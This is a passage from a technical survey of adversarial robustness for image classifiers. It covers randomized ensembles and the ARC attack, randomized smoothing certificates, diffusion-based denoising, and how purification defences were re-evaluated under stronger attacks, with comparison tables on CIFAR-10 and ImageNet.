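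Defenders can also convert a random classifier into a deterministic one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) does this for classifiers that add noise to their input, by making a set of draws in advance and taking a majority vote over them for every prediction. With enough draws, the deterministic version's error under attack is at most about twice the random version's, because a majority vote can be wrong only where at least half of the draws are wrong.

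### Boosted adversarial training

Pinot and colleagues turned their second theorem into a training method, boosted adversarial training. They train one network by adversarial training, generate adversarial examples against it, and train a second network on those examples in the ordinary way. In their reported tests, the system used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2.

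On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the mixture had an accuracy of 0.55 under PGD, compared with 0.42 for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was 0.80 for the mixture and 0.83 for the single network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy under attack rose from 0.26 to 0.40. The attack ran for 100 steps and used the expected loss over the two networks. This is EOT without its usual sampling error, because with only two networks the attacker can compute the average exactly.

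Even so, the accuracy of 0.55 looks too high. An attacker could ignore the second network and run ordinary PGD on the first. If the first network is as robust as the adversarially trained baseline, it will classify 42% of images correctly under this attack. Even if the second network were always right, the mixture's accuracy would be 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.536. The attack designed for the mixture did slightly worse than this simpler attack, which suggests that it was missing adversarial examples.

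### How an averaged loss misses its target

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, traced the problem to the averaging itself. For an ensemble of linear models with weights wᵢ and a label y of +1 or −1, the gradient of the expected loss is

$$g = -y\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\lambda_i w_i ,$$

where each λᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger the closer model i is to making an error. This is also the direction of the gradient for one linear model whose weights are a blend of the members' weights. PGD therefore attacks that blended model, which the system never uses.

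Suppose the attacker can move an image by a distance of 1 in the ℓ2 norm. Model A makes an error if the image moves 0.9 in one direction, and model B if it moves 0.9 in another direction, 120° away. Moving the image in either direction fools one model but not the other, so if each model is chosen with equal probability, the true accuracy under attack is 50%. The averaged gradient points midway between the two directions, 60° from each. A move of 1 along it takes the image only cos 60° = 0.5 towards each boundary, less than the 0.9 needed. An attack that follows this gradient therefore fools neither model, and the measured accuracy is 100%.

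More steps would not help, because the averaged loss is highest at the midway point. If each model's score is the distance to its boundary, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.51 there, compared with 0.48 at the point that fools model A. Dbouk and Shanbhag saw a similar effect in deep networks. When they restarted the averaged attack ten times from random points and kept the result with the highest loss, one ensemble's accuracy was 62.95%, slightly higher than the 61.10% after the plain version of the attack.

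Their alternative, called ARC (short for "attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), deals with the models one at a time:

1. Sort the models by probability, with the most likely first.
2. Approximate the first model as linear around the current image, and find its nearest decision boundary and the shortest way there.
3. Add a push in that direction, strong enough to cross the boundary if it is within reach, and scale the result back to the permitted step size.
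4. Work out the ensemble's expected accuracy on the new image, and keep the change unless accuracy has gone up.
5. Repeat this for each of the other models, then start another round from the new image.

In the example with models A and B, ARC crosses A's boundary first. It then searches for a change that fools B as well. This fails, but ARC still ends up with a change that fools one model. For linear models with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC always finds a harmful change if one exists and every model classifies the original input correctly. It may not find the most harmful change, and the proof doesn't extend to deep networks.

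They retrained the defence of Pinot and colleagues on five kinds of network and chose the probabilities that looked best under averaged PGD, about 0.9 for the adversarially trained network and 0.1 for the other. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Single adversarially trained model, PGD | Ensemble, averaged PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
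| MobileNetV1 | 49.2% | 59.3% | 44.6% |
| VGG-16 | 49.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |

Under ARC, every ensemble was less robust than the single network it contained. The pattern was the same on ImageNet at 4/255, where the single model scored 24.3% and the ensemble scored 35.9% under averaged PGD but 19.5% under ARC. The arithmetic used above shows the weakness of averaged PGD much more clearly here. Ordinary PGD on the first ResNet-20 alone would limit the ensemble to 0.9 × 45.7% + 10%, or about 51%, which is ten points below the figure from averaged PGD.

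The table's comparison is slightly unfair to the ensembles, because the single models were attacked only with PGD, and ARC, which was used on the ensembles, may be stronger. But Dbouk and Shanbhag also varied the probability of choosing each network while attacking with ARC, and accuracy was always highest when the system used only the adversarially trained network.

They also tested an ensemble of three networks trained by DVERGE, a method meant to give each network different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the adversarial examples made for the others, but none of those made for itself. Choosing among the three with equal probability gave an accuracy of 43.4% under averaged PGD and 14.9% under ARC. Accuracy would have been about 67% if no single change had fooled more than one network. Low transfer between models is therefore weak evidence of a matching penny gap, since an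 attacker who looks for a change that fools several models at once can often find one.

### When a mixture helps

A year later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when drawing between two models beats using the better one. Let a₁ and a₂ be the models' robust accuracies, and let p be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same change. Drawing helps if and only if

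$$p > |a_1 - a_2| .$$

The best probabilities are then always one half each, and the robust accuracy is (a₁ + a₂ + p)/2. If the condition fails, the defender's optimal strategy is to use the more robust model every time.

For example, if two models each have a robust accuracy of 45% and p is 10%, their mixture has a robust accuracy of 50%. If the second model's robust accuracy were only 30%, the 15-point difference would exceed p, and the defender should use the first model alone. The models therefore need to be about equally robust as well as different.

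Boosted adversarial training does badly on this test because its second network has almost no robustness. With a₂ = 0, p can be at most 1 − a₁, so the formula gives at most one half, and the pair cannot exceed 50% unless the first network does so alone. This rules out both the 55% that Pinot and colleagues reported and the 61.1% in the table. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that Zhang and colleagues also broke the defence independently in 2022.

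For larger ensembles, choosing one member at random is provably never less robust than using the worst member. Averaging the members' scores carries no such guarantee. Random choice among M equally robust models can at best divide the error rate under attack by M, and only if no single change to an input causes errors in two of them.

Their own training method, BARRE, starts with ordinary adversarial training. Each later network starts from the previous network's weights and trains on adversarial examples made against the whole random ensemble, including itself. This keeps the new network from becoming an easy target, as the second network in boosted adversarial training was. The method also periodically recalculates the best probabilities during training. They compared BARRE with a simple baseline that chooses at random among networks adversarially trained separately from different random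 starting weights. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a slightly improved version of ARC.

| Network | One model | Separately trained models | BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 5 models | 42.0% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| MobileNetV1, 5 models | 46.2% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| ResNet-18, 4 models | 48.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from having several robust networks to draw from, which alone adds about 3 to 4 points. BARRE adds another 0.3 to 1.6 points.

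Choosing one model at random doesn't seem to be more robust than averaging the scores of all the models. Four ResNet-18 networks trained by MRBoost, a method for ensembles that average their scores, reached 52.15% robust accuracy, and four trained by BARRE, with one chosen at random for each prediction, reached 52.13%. The MRBoost ensemble needed four times as much computation per prediction, though both ensembles require storing four networks. Dbouk and Shanbhag also point out that a single larger network with adversarial training can match MRBoost with the same amount of computation. The best argument for BARRE is therefore that it gives a device with plenty of memory but little processing power some extra robustness without slowing its predictions.

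These results depend on how well ARC attacks an ensemble. ARC's guarantee for linear models covers finding a harmful change, but not necessarily the worst one. Gnecco-Heredia (July 2023) argued in *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* that existing attacks on mixtures each lacked at least one of two desirable properties, and proposed the lattice climber attack. BARRE's lead over separately trained networks is small enough that a better attack could erase it.

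## Voting over Gaussian noise and the guarantee it gives

Randomised smoothing is a random defence that comes with a proof. The system makes many copies of an image, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classifies each copy with an ordinary network f, and returns the class with the most votes. With unlimited copies, this gives the smoothed classifier

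$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

An attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely. The vote shares therefore cannot change much, whatever f is, and a class with a large enough lead still wins the vote.

### From differential privacy to a tight radius

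Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, took their argument from research on keeping database records secret. Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation so that changing one record hardly changes the distribution of results. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. Suppose a network A with a noise layer satisfies

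$$\mathbb{P}(A(x)\in S) \le e^{\gamma}\, \mathbb{P}(A(x')\in S) + \beta$$

for any two images x and x′ that differ by no more than the attacker's budget, and for any set S of outputs. Each class's average score then obeys the same inequality. It follows that no permitted change can alter the prediction if the leading score is more than e²ᵞ times the runner-up's score plus (1 + eᵞ)β. With γ = 0.5 and β = 0.01, a runner-up at 0.20 requires a leader above 0.57. Their system, PixelDP, brought certificates to ImageNet, but it certified only 16% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

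Li and colleagues proved a stronger bound later that year. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then found the best possible bound for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Their proof asks how badly f could behave. Suppose f answers A on a share p_A of the noisy copies of x, and the attacker moves the image by δ. Any noisy image z could have come from x or from x + δ. The second origin is more likely than the first by a factor of

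$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst possible f answers A wherever this factor is lowest, because those answers count towards the vote at x but contribute least at x + δ. It therefore answers A everywhere behind a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and something else beyond it. To collect a share p_A at x, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in front of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. After the move, A's share is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). By the same reasoning, a runner-up with share p_B rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). A stays ahead as long as ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

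$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

For example, suppose σ = 0.5 and the leading class gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up 1%. The inverse normal values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. The noise is much larger than this, with a typical ℓ2 length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28, over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot certify a radius larger than R. For every perturbation δ longer than R, some network has the same vote shares at x but a different majority at x + δ. For a linear classifier, R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. The cat-and-dog classifier with a score of 0.5 has weights of ℓ2 length 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.554, so its boundary lies 0.5/0.554 ≈ 0.90 away. With σ = 0.5, it labels about 96.4% of noisy copies "cat", and the formula also gives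 0.90. Smoothing leaves this classifier unchanged, so any gain in robustness must come from the bends in a non-linear network's decision boundary or from how the network is trained.

A guarantee is also possible without voting. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021) studied a system that adds noise once and returns the resulting answer. They report a guaranteed accuracy of 0.45 on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, with clean accuracy above 0.82. A shift of length r can lower the system's probability of being right by at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, which is 38 points for r = σ = 0.5. If 90% of an image's noisy copies get the right label, a single draw after such a shift may be right only 61% of the time, but the majority is still right. The fixed-seed experiment by Lucas and colleagues also suggested that smoothing's robustness under attack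 comes from the vote rather than the unpredictability of the noise.

### Counting the votes

No one can compute the exact vote shares of a deep network, so the system has to estimate them. The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues works as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the candidate's votes.
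3. Compute a lower confidence limit for the candidate's true vote share, chosen so that the limit is too high with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the limit exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

The fresh copies are necessary because a class might have led the first batch by luck. The radius formula is simpler here because the procedure gives all the remaining votes to a single rival, which can only make the radius too small.

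If 99,000 of the 100,000 votes agree and σ = 0.5, the lower confidence limit on the winning class's probability is about 98.9% and the radius is 1.14, slightly less than the 1.16 that a true probability of 99% would give. With 990 votes out of 1,000, the radius drops to about 0.99.

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that the true share is 1. If the true share were p, all n votes would agree with probability pⁿ, so the lower limit after a unanimous vote is α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 0.999931, and its inverse normal value is 3.81. With these settings, the procedure can therefore never certify a radius above about 3.8σ, even for a network that always gives the same answer. The maximum radius grows very slowly with n. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes 24 million.

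This is why σ has to be large. At σ = 8/255, or 0.031, the cat-and-dog classifier also gave the same label to a million noisy copies, but that certifies a radius of only 0.14. The true distance to the boundary is 0.90, or 29 standard deviations, and sampling cannot measure the probability of crossing it because that probability is so small. At σ = 0.5, the same boundary is 1.8 standard deviations away, and sampling can easily measure the probability.

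*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival deterministic method, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses, and that reducing this chance, α, takes far more noisy copies. The second claim seems overstated. Cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the largest radius that 100,000 votes can certify only from 3.81σ to about 3.64σ, and doubling the number of votes restores it exactly. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α. Users who need absolute certainty do still need a deterministic method.

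A system that only needs a label can use far fewer copies. The prediction procedure returns the leading class if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, and abstains otherwise. It returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can exploit the option to abstain. Moving an image almost as far as its certified radius may leave the vote at 55 to 45. The smoothed classifier still gives the right answer, but with 100 copies and α = 0.001, the test requires at least 67 votes for one of two classes, so the system would usually abstain. This may suit an attacker who only wants to stop it from working.

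### One noise level or several

A larger σ raises the cap on the radius but makes the images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 votes per image, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ. The first three rows of the table show certified accuracy with a fixed σ.

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
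|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

The zeros come from the cap. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.8, however robust the model is.

The best σ varies from image to image, but choosing it separately for each image can invalidate the certificate, because the attacker's change might also alter the choice. Sun and colleagues prove that the certificate still holds if σ stays constant within the certified region. They train a second smoothed network to choose σ, certify that choice by voting, and take the smaller of the radii certified for the choice of σ and for the classification. Each of the two votes gets half of the permitted failure probability.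 Certifying an image takes 22.6 seconds instead of 14.1.

The table only partly supports their description of the result as strong performance at both small and large radii, which no fixed σ can provide. The adaptive system scores below plain σ = 0.5 at every listed radius up to 1.25, even though they fine-tuned its classifier and not the fixed ones. It moves ahead only beyond 1.6, where σ = 0.5 reaches its cap. On ImageNet, it does slightly worse than σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.5, and at radius 2.0 it certifies 17.0% of images, compared with 24.0% for σ = 1.0. It suits a user who wants one system that gives some guarantee at every radius and who can accept some loss of accuracy.

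### Training a network to win its own vote

The theorem holds for any network, but an ordinary one does badly on heavily noisy images. Cohen and colleagues, like Lecuyer and colleagues, therefore trained on images with the same noise added. With σ fixed, the certified radius depends only on the vote shares, and it grows faster as the leading class's share approaches 100%. At σ = 0.5, raising that share from 90% to 99% increases the radius from 0.64 to 1.16.

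Later methods train more directly for those extra votes. SmoothAdv (2019) applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. A vote count has no useful gradient, so the attack uses the network's probabilities averaged over noisy copies of the input, much as EOT does. The network then trains on noisy versions of the resulting adversarial examples. MACER (2020) instead makes maximising the certified radius part of the training objective.

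Consistency regularisation, also from 2020, adds a penalty when the network gives different answers to different noisy copies. Let f(x + η) now stand for the network's class probabilities on one copy, and f̄(x) for their average over the noise. The regulariser is

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\eta\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\bar f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\eta)\big)\Big] + \kappa\, H\big(\bar f(x)\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much each copy's probabilities differ from the average. H is the entropy, which is low when the average strongly favours one class. Without the entropy term, a network could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every class the same probability on every copy. The settings λ and κ control the strength of the two terms.

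*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) collects figures showing that noise training alone certifies 22% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0. The other three methods each certify about 38%, so using one of them seems to matter more than which one is used. They can also reduce clean accuracy. The consistency-trained ImageNet model with the best result at radius 0.5 has 55% clean accuracy, compared with 67% for noise training.

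### Denoising before classification

Training a separate network for each noise level takes a lot of compute and gives up the accuracy of the best existing classifiers. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and leaves the classifier unchanged. The proof still applies because f can be any function, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

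Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to remove noise from images of the form √a·x + √(1 − a)·η, where η here has standard deviation 1 and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. Smoothing produces x + ση instead. Multiplying that by √a gives the diffusion model's format if

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

For σ = 1, this gives a = 0.5. The diffusion model uses pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as usual. Its σ = 1 therefore corresponds to 0.5 on the usual scale, and its certified radii must be halved too.

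A diffusion model normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues instead took its best estimate of the clean image after one step. This was faster and made the classifier more accurate, apparently because each further step adds new noise and causes the model to add details that weren't in the original image. A publicly available diffusion model and classifier, neither of them retrained, certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0, the combination certified 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained model in their comparison.

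Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, offer an explanation for this. The denoised image equals

$$x + \frac{\sqrt{1-a}}{\sqrt a}\,(\eta - \hat\eta),$$

where η̂ is the model's estimate of the noise. The factor in front is σ, so the same error in the estimate distorts the image more at higher noise levels, and the classifier then sees pictures unlike those it trained on. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps. Hedayatnia and colleagues go further by applying gradient steps to the random noise itself, searching for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, and then training on those failures.

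Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, do without the separate denoiser. They first train one network to give similar internal representations to versions of an image with slightly different amounts of noise, and different representations to different images. They then fine-tune it to classify noisy images, with a consistency term. With 10,000 votes, their smaller model takes 6 seconds to certify an ImageNet picture, while the diffusion approach took almost 4 minutes on the same type of processor.

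The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. Except for the adaptive system of Sun and colleagues, each figure is the best result across several noise levels, so one row can combine results from different models.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 16% | not given | not given |
| Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% | 37% | 19% |
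| Consistency regularisation | 50% | 44% | 24% |
| SmoothAdv | 56% | 43% | 27% |
| MACER | 57% | 43% | 25% |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Single denoising classifier (Lei and colleagues) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Training on hard noise (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| σ chosen for each image (Sun and colleagues) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

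The highest row is also the least certain, because Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images. Their 74% has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it does not clearly beat the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. When Hedayatnia and colleagues reran a diffusion denoiser with an ordinarily fine-tuned classifier, it certified 68% at radius 0.5 and 39% at radius 2.0, so their own method improved on it by one point at radius 2.0.

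Lei and colleagues claim to outperform the diffusion approach at every radius, but they reran it with a smaller classifier, which certified 61.0% at radius 0.5. The figures originally reported for the diffusion approach are higher than theirs at radii 0.5 and 1.0. Their clearest contributions are speed and a modest gain at large radii.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much larger gains for changes measured in the ℓ1 norm. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 84.3% at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0, where the best earlier method in its comparison has 29.2%. The method also certifies images nearly ten times faster, because it replaces most of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network around the image. Standard smoothing needs no assumption about the network, but a certificate based on an approximation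 is a proof only if the approximation error is also bounded, and deep networks can be far from linear even close to an image. The paper's figures should not be ranked alongside sampled certificates until someone has independently checked whether that error is bounded.

### Cost, the ℓ∞ norm and rounding

The original procedure took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. Some diffusion methods are far slower. Lei and colleagues measured 52 minutes for one ImageNet image with DensePure, which denoises each copy in several steps and repeats the process to take a vote. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. The original system took 0.15 seconds for an ImageNet image, though it still had to run the network on 100 copies.

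The guarantee is also a poor match for the usual ℓ∞ budgets. An attacker who changes each of an image's d values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 1.74, so a certificate must reach that radius to cover the whole budget. Sun and colleagues report certified accuracy of at most 8.8% at a radius of 1.75. Adversarially trained models keep an accuracy of 45% or more at 8/255 under strong attacks, though without a proof.

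The gap is wider on ImageNet. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 numbers, so a budget of 4/255 needs a radius of about 6.1. With σ = 1, 100,000 votes can certify a radius of at most 3.8. A radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only if every number moves by less than a third of one brightness step.

A better proof for the same noise cannot close this gap. Cohen and colleagues showed that vote shares under normal noise certify an ℓ2 ball and nothing beyond it, and the corners of the ℓ∞ budget lie outside that ball whenever ε√d exceeds R. They also suggested that larger images might tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels shrinks a 224-pixel-wide image to 56 and cuts the noise to a quarter, so the larger image should remain recognisable with σ four times as high. The radius would then grow as fast as √d, and the ℓ∞ guarantee would stay the same instead of shrinking. In practice,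 however, the ImageNet experiments use the same noise levels as those on CIFAR-10, and at σ = 1 the original system's clean accuracy has already fallen to 44%.

The guarantee can also fail because the theorem assumes exact real numbers, while a computer rounds each sum. The rounding can depend on the pixel's value before the noise was added, so the last digits of the noisy value may carry information about the original. Someone could in principle build a network that uses those digits to classify every noisy copy of one image as "cat" and every noisy copy of a nearly identical image as "dog". The procedure would certify the first image to 3.8σ, although a tiny change flips the answer. An ordinary trained network is unlikely to behave like this, but the proof is supposed to cover every network.

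Whole-number arithmetic can fix the problem for 8-bit images, whose pixel values are whole numbers. The system draws normal noise on the same scale and rounds it to a whole number before adding it to the pixel. The addition is exact, and the result is the same as adding unrounded noise and then rounding the sum. Rounding therefore counts as the first step of f, which the theorem allows. This works as long as the random number generator reproduces the rounded normal distribution accurately and the attacker also submits 8-bit images.

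### What a certificate does not promise

A certificate guarantees that the label will not change within a given radius, but the label may still be wrong. If the base model classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a cat image as "dog", the system certifies "dog" with a radius of 1.16 at σ = 0.5. Researchers can exclude such cases from certified accuracy because they know the true labels of their test images, but a user who sees only a label and a radius cannot tell whether the label is correct.

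A large radius also does not show that an image is free of tampering. Suppose a picture has a certified radius of 0.5 and an attacker moves it by 2. The altered picture may lie deep inside the wrong class and receive a large radius too. Its certificate guarantees that every image within that radius of it gets the same label. If the user knows that the attacker moved the picture by less than this radius, the original must have had that label too.

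The confidence level applies to each image separately. At α = 0.001, a run over 10,000 images could produce ten false certificates on average. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the underlying network f, which an attacker may be able to reach directly, without the noise and the vote. It also covers only changes within the ℓ2 radius, and even a slight rotation usually falls outside it.

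## Adding noise and then removing it with a generative model

A denoiser can also protect a classifier without smoothing's vote or proof of robustness. In adversarial purification, a generative model redraws each incoming image, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The generative model has learned only what natural images look like, so the designer doesn't need to retrain the classifier or guess which norm the attacker will use. The redrawn image is meant to leave out the perturbation, since natural images don't contain one.

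### Two early purifiers

PixelDefend argued in 2018 that adversarial examples mostly lie where a generative model assigns low probability. The defence searches for the most probable image within the perturbation budget around the input. The paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary classifier at a perturbation size of 0.031, and said that vanishing gradients and the amount of computation needed ruled out an attack on the whole system. Athalye and colleagues got around both obstacles with BPDA, reducing accuracy to the 9% given earlier.

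*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) replaces the input with a similar image, found by searching the outputs of a generator network. Athalye and colleagues found that some of the digits the generator can produce are themselves adversarial examples, which a perfect search would return unchanged. Their attack was limited only because the actual search is imperfect. Samangouei and colleagues warned that their defence depends on a well-trained generator and on settings that are hard to choose without knowing the attack.

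### How DiffPure works

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model instead. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, calls their system, DiffPure, the canonical diffusion-based defence for images. It has three stages:

1. Add noise to the image x in the same format as in denoised smoothing, √a·x + √(1 − a)·η.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the direction of more probable images, and the system moves a little that way and adds a little fresh noise.
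3. Give the result to the classifier.

For the ℓ∞ tests on CIFAR-10, a is about 0.90 and there are 100 denoising steps. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8, so nobody could tell from a single noisy pixel whether an attacker had changed it.

Noisy copies of the original and altered images can still be told apart by looking at the whole image. An attacker who uses the full ℓ∞ budget moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, while the noise along that direction has a standard deviation of only about 0.17, so the two sets of noisy copies are centred about ten standard deviations apart. The noise therefore doesn't erase the perturbation. Instead, it makes the diffusion model regenerate the fine detail, and the defence works only if the model produces natural detail rather than the attacker's.

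Adding more noise makes the model regenerate more of the image, but it also destroys more of the information that identifies the object. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) found that as they added noise, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose until they used about twice as many noising steps as DiffPure, then declined.

Nie and colleagues support the method with two theorems, neither of which shows that it removes a perturbation. The first proves that the distributions of clean and adversarial images move closer together as noise increases, but not that they are close at the level used. The second bounds the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x, with high probability:

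$$\|\hat{x} - x\| \le \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma} - 1}\; C_1 + \gamma\, C_2 ,$$

where γ grows with the noise, C₁ depends on the image size and the confidence required, and C₂ depends on the diffusion model. The first term is the attacker's entire change, and the other two only add to it. The bound is therefore smallest when there is no purification at all.

The experimental claims were much stronger. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained model of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 40.93%, compared with 37.89%. Nie and colleagues used 512 random test images per dataset because the attacks were slow. They also tested types of change that the adversarially trained networks had not been trained on. When the attacker warped the image slightly, a network trained against ℓ∞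 changes kept only 4.8% accuracy, while DiffPure kept 55.0%.

### Getting a usable gradient

To get the gradient of the whole system, an attacker has to backpropagate through 100 steps, each a run of a large network, and the gradient may vanish or explode. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate values from every step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 steps into 40 gigabytes of memory. Because every step draws new noise, the attacker also has to average the gradient over many runs of the whole system.

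Nie and colleagues dealt with the memory problem by using the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process instead of storing the intermediate values. The result is exact if the numerical solver makes no errors. They checked this on a one-dimensional example with a known answer, which is much simpler than a purifier that handles inputs of 3,072 numbers.

They also ran Square Attack, which left 85.4% accuracy. It did worse than the gradient attacks, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. But they noticed that the version of AutoAttack for deterministic models sometimes beat the version that averages over random draws. An attack that ignores the randomness should not do better than one that accounts for it, unless the second is working badly.

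The adjoint method was a poor way to compute gradients for the attack. Lee and Kim instead computed them directly through a shortened purifier, since a diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. They then tested the resulting images on the full purifier. With 200 steps of PGD and 20 random draws per step, accuracy fell to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under PGD with the adjoint method's gradients. The choice of attack also mattered, since AutoAttack with the direct gradients reduced accuracy only to 63.60%.

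*DiffAttack* (2023) avoids the shortcut by splitting the computation into segments. The attacker stores only the image at the start of each segment, then works backwards, rerunning one segment at a time to recover the values that backpropagation needs. This takes extra computation but little memory. The attack also adds a loss at intermediate steps that makes the reconstruction less accurate, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain intact. It lowered accuracy by over 20 points more than the best earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, and by over 10 points more on ImageNet.

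*ADBM* (2024) combined similar recomputation with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws per step, and reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 45.83%. Attacking one image this way takes 200 × 20 × 100 = 400,000 forward runs of the denoiser, not counting backward passes. The result is so close to Lee and Kim's that their shortened purifier seems to have been a good substitute.

The table includes two related purifiers. ADP repeatedly moves the image towards higher probability, and GDMP uses a diffusion model and steers its output to resemble the input. In every row, the attacker can submit each altered image once.

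| Defence | Images and budget | Earlier test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 0.031 | 46% | 9% (Athalye and colleagues) |
| ADP | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.9% | 33.5% (Lee and Kim) |
| GDMP | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.6% | 24.1% (Lee and Kim) |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 70.6% | 46.8% (Lee and Kim), 45.8% (*ADBM*) |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 78.6% | 79.5% (Lee and Kim) |
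| DiffPure | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 40.9% | 38.7% (Lee and Kim) |

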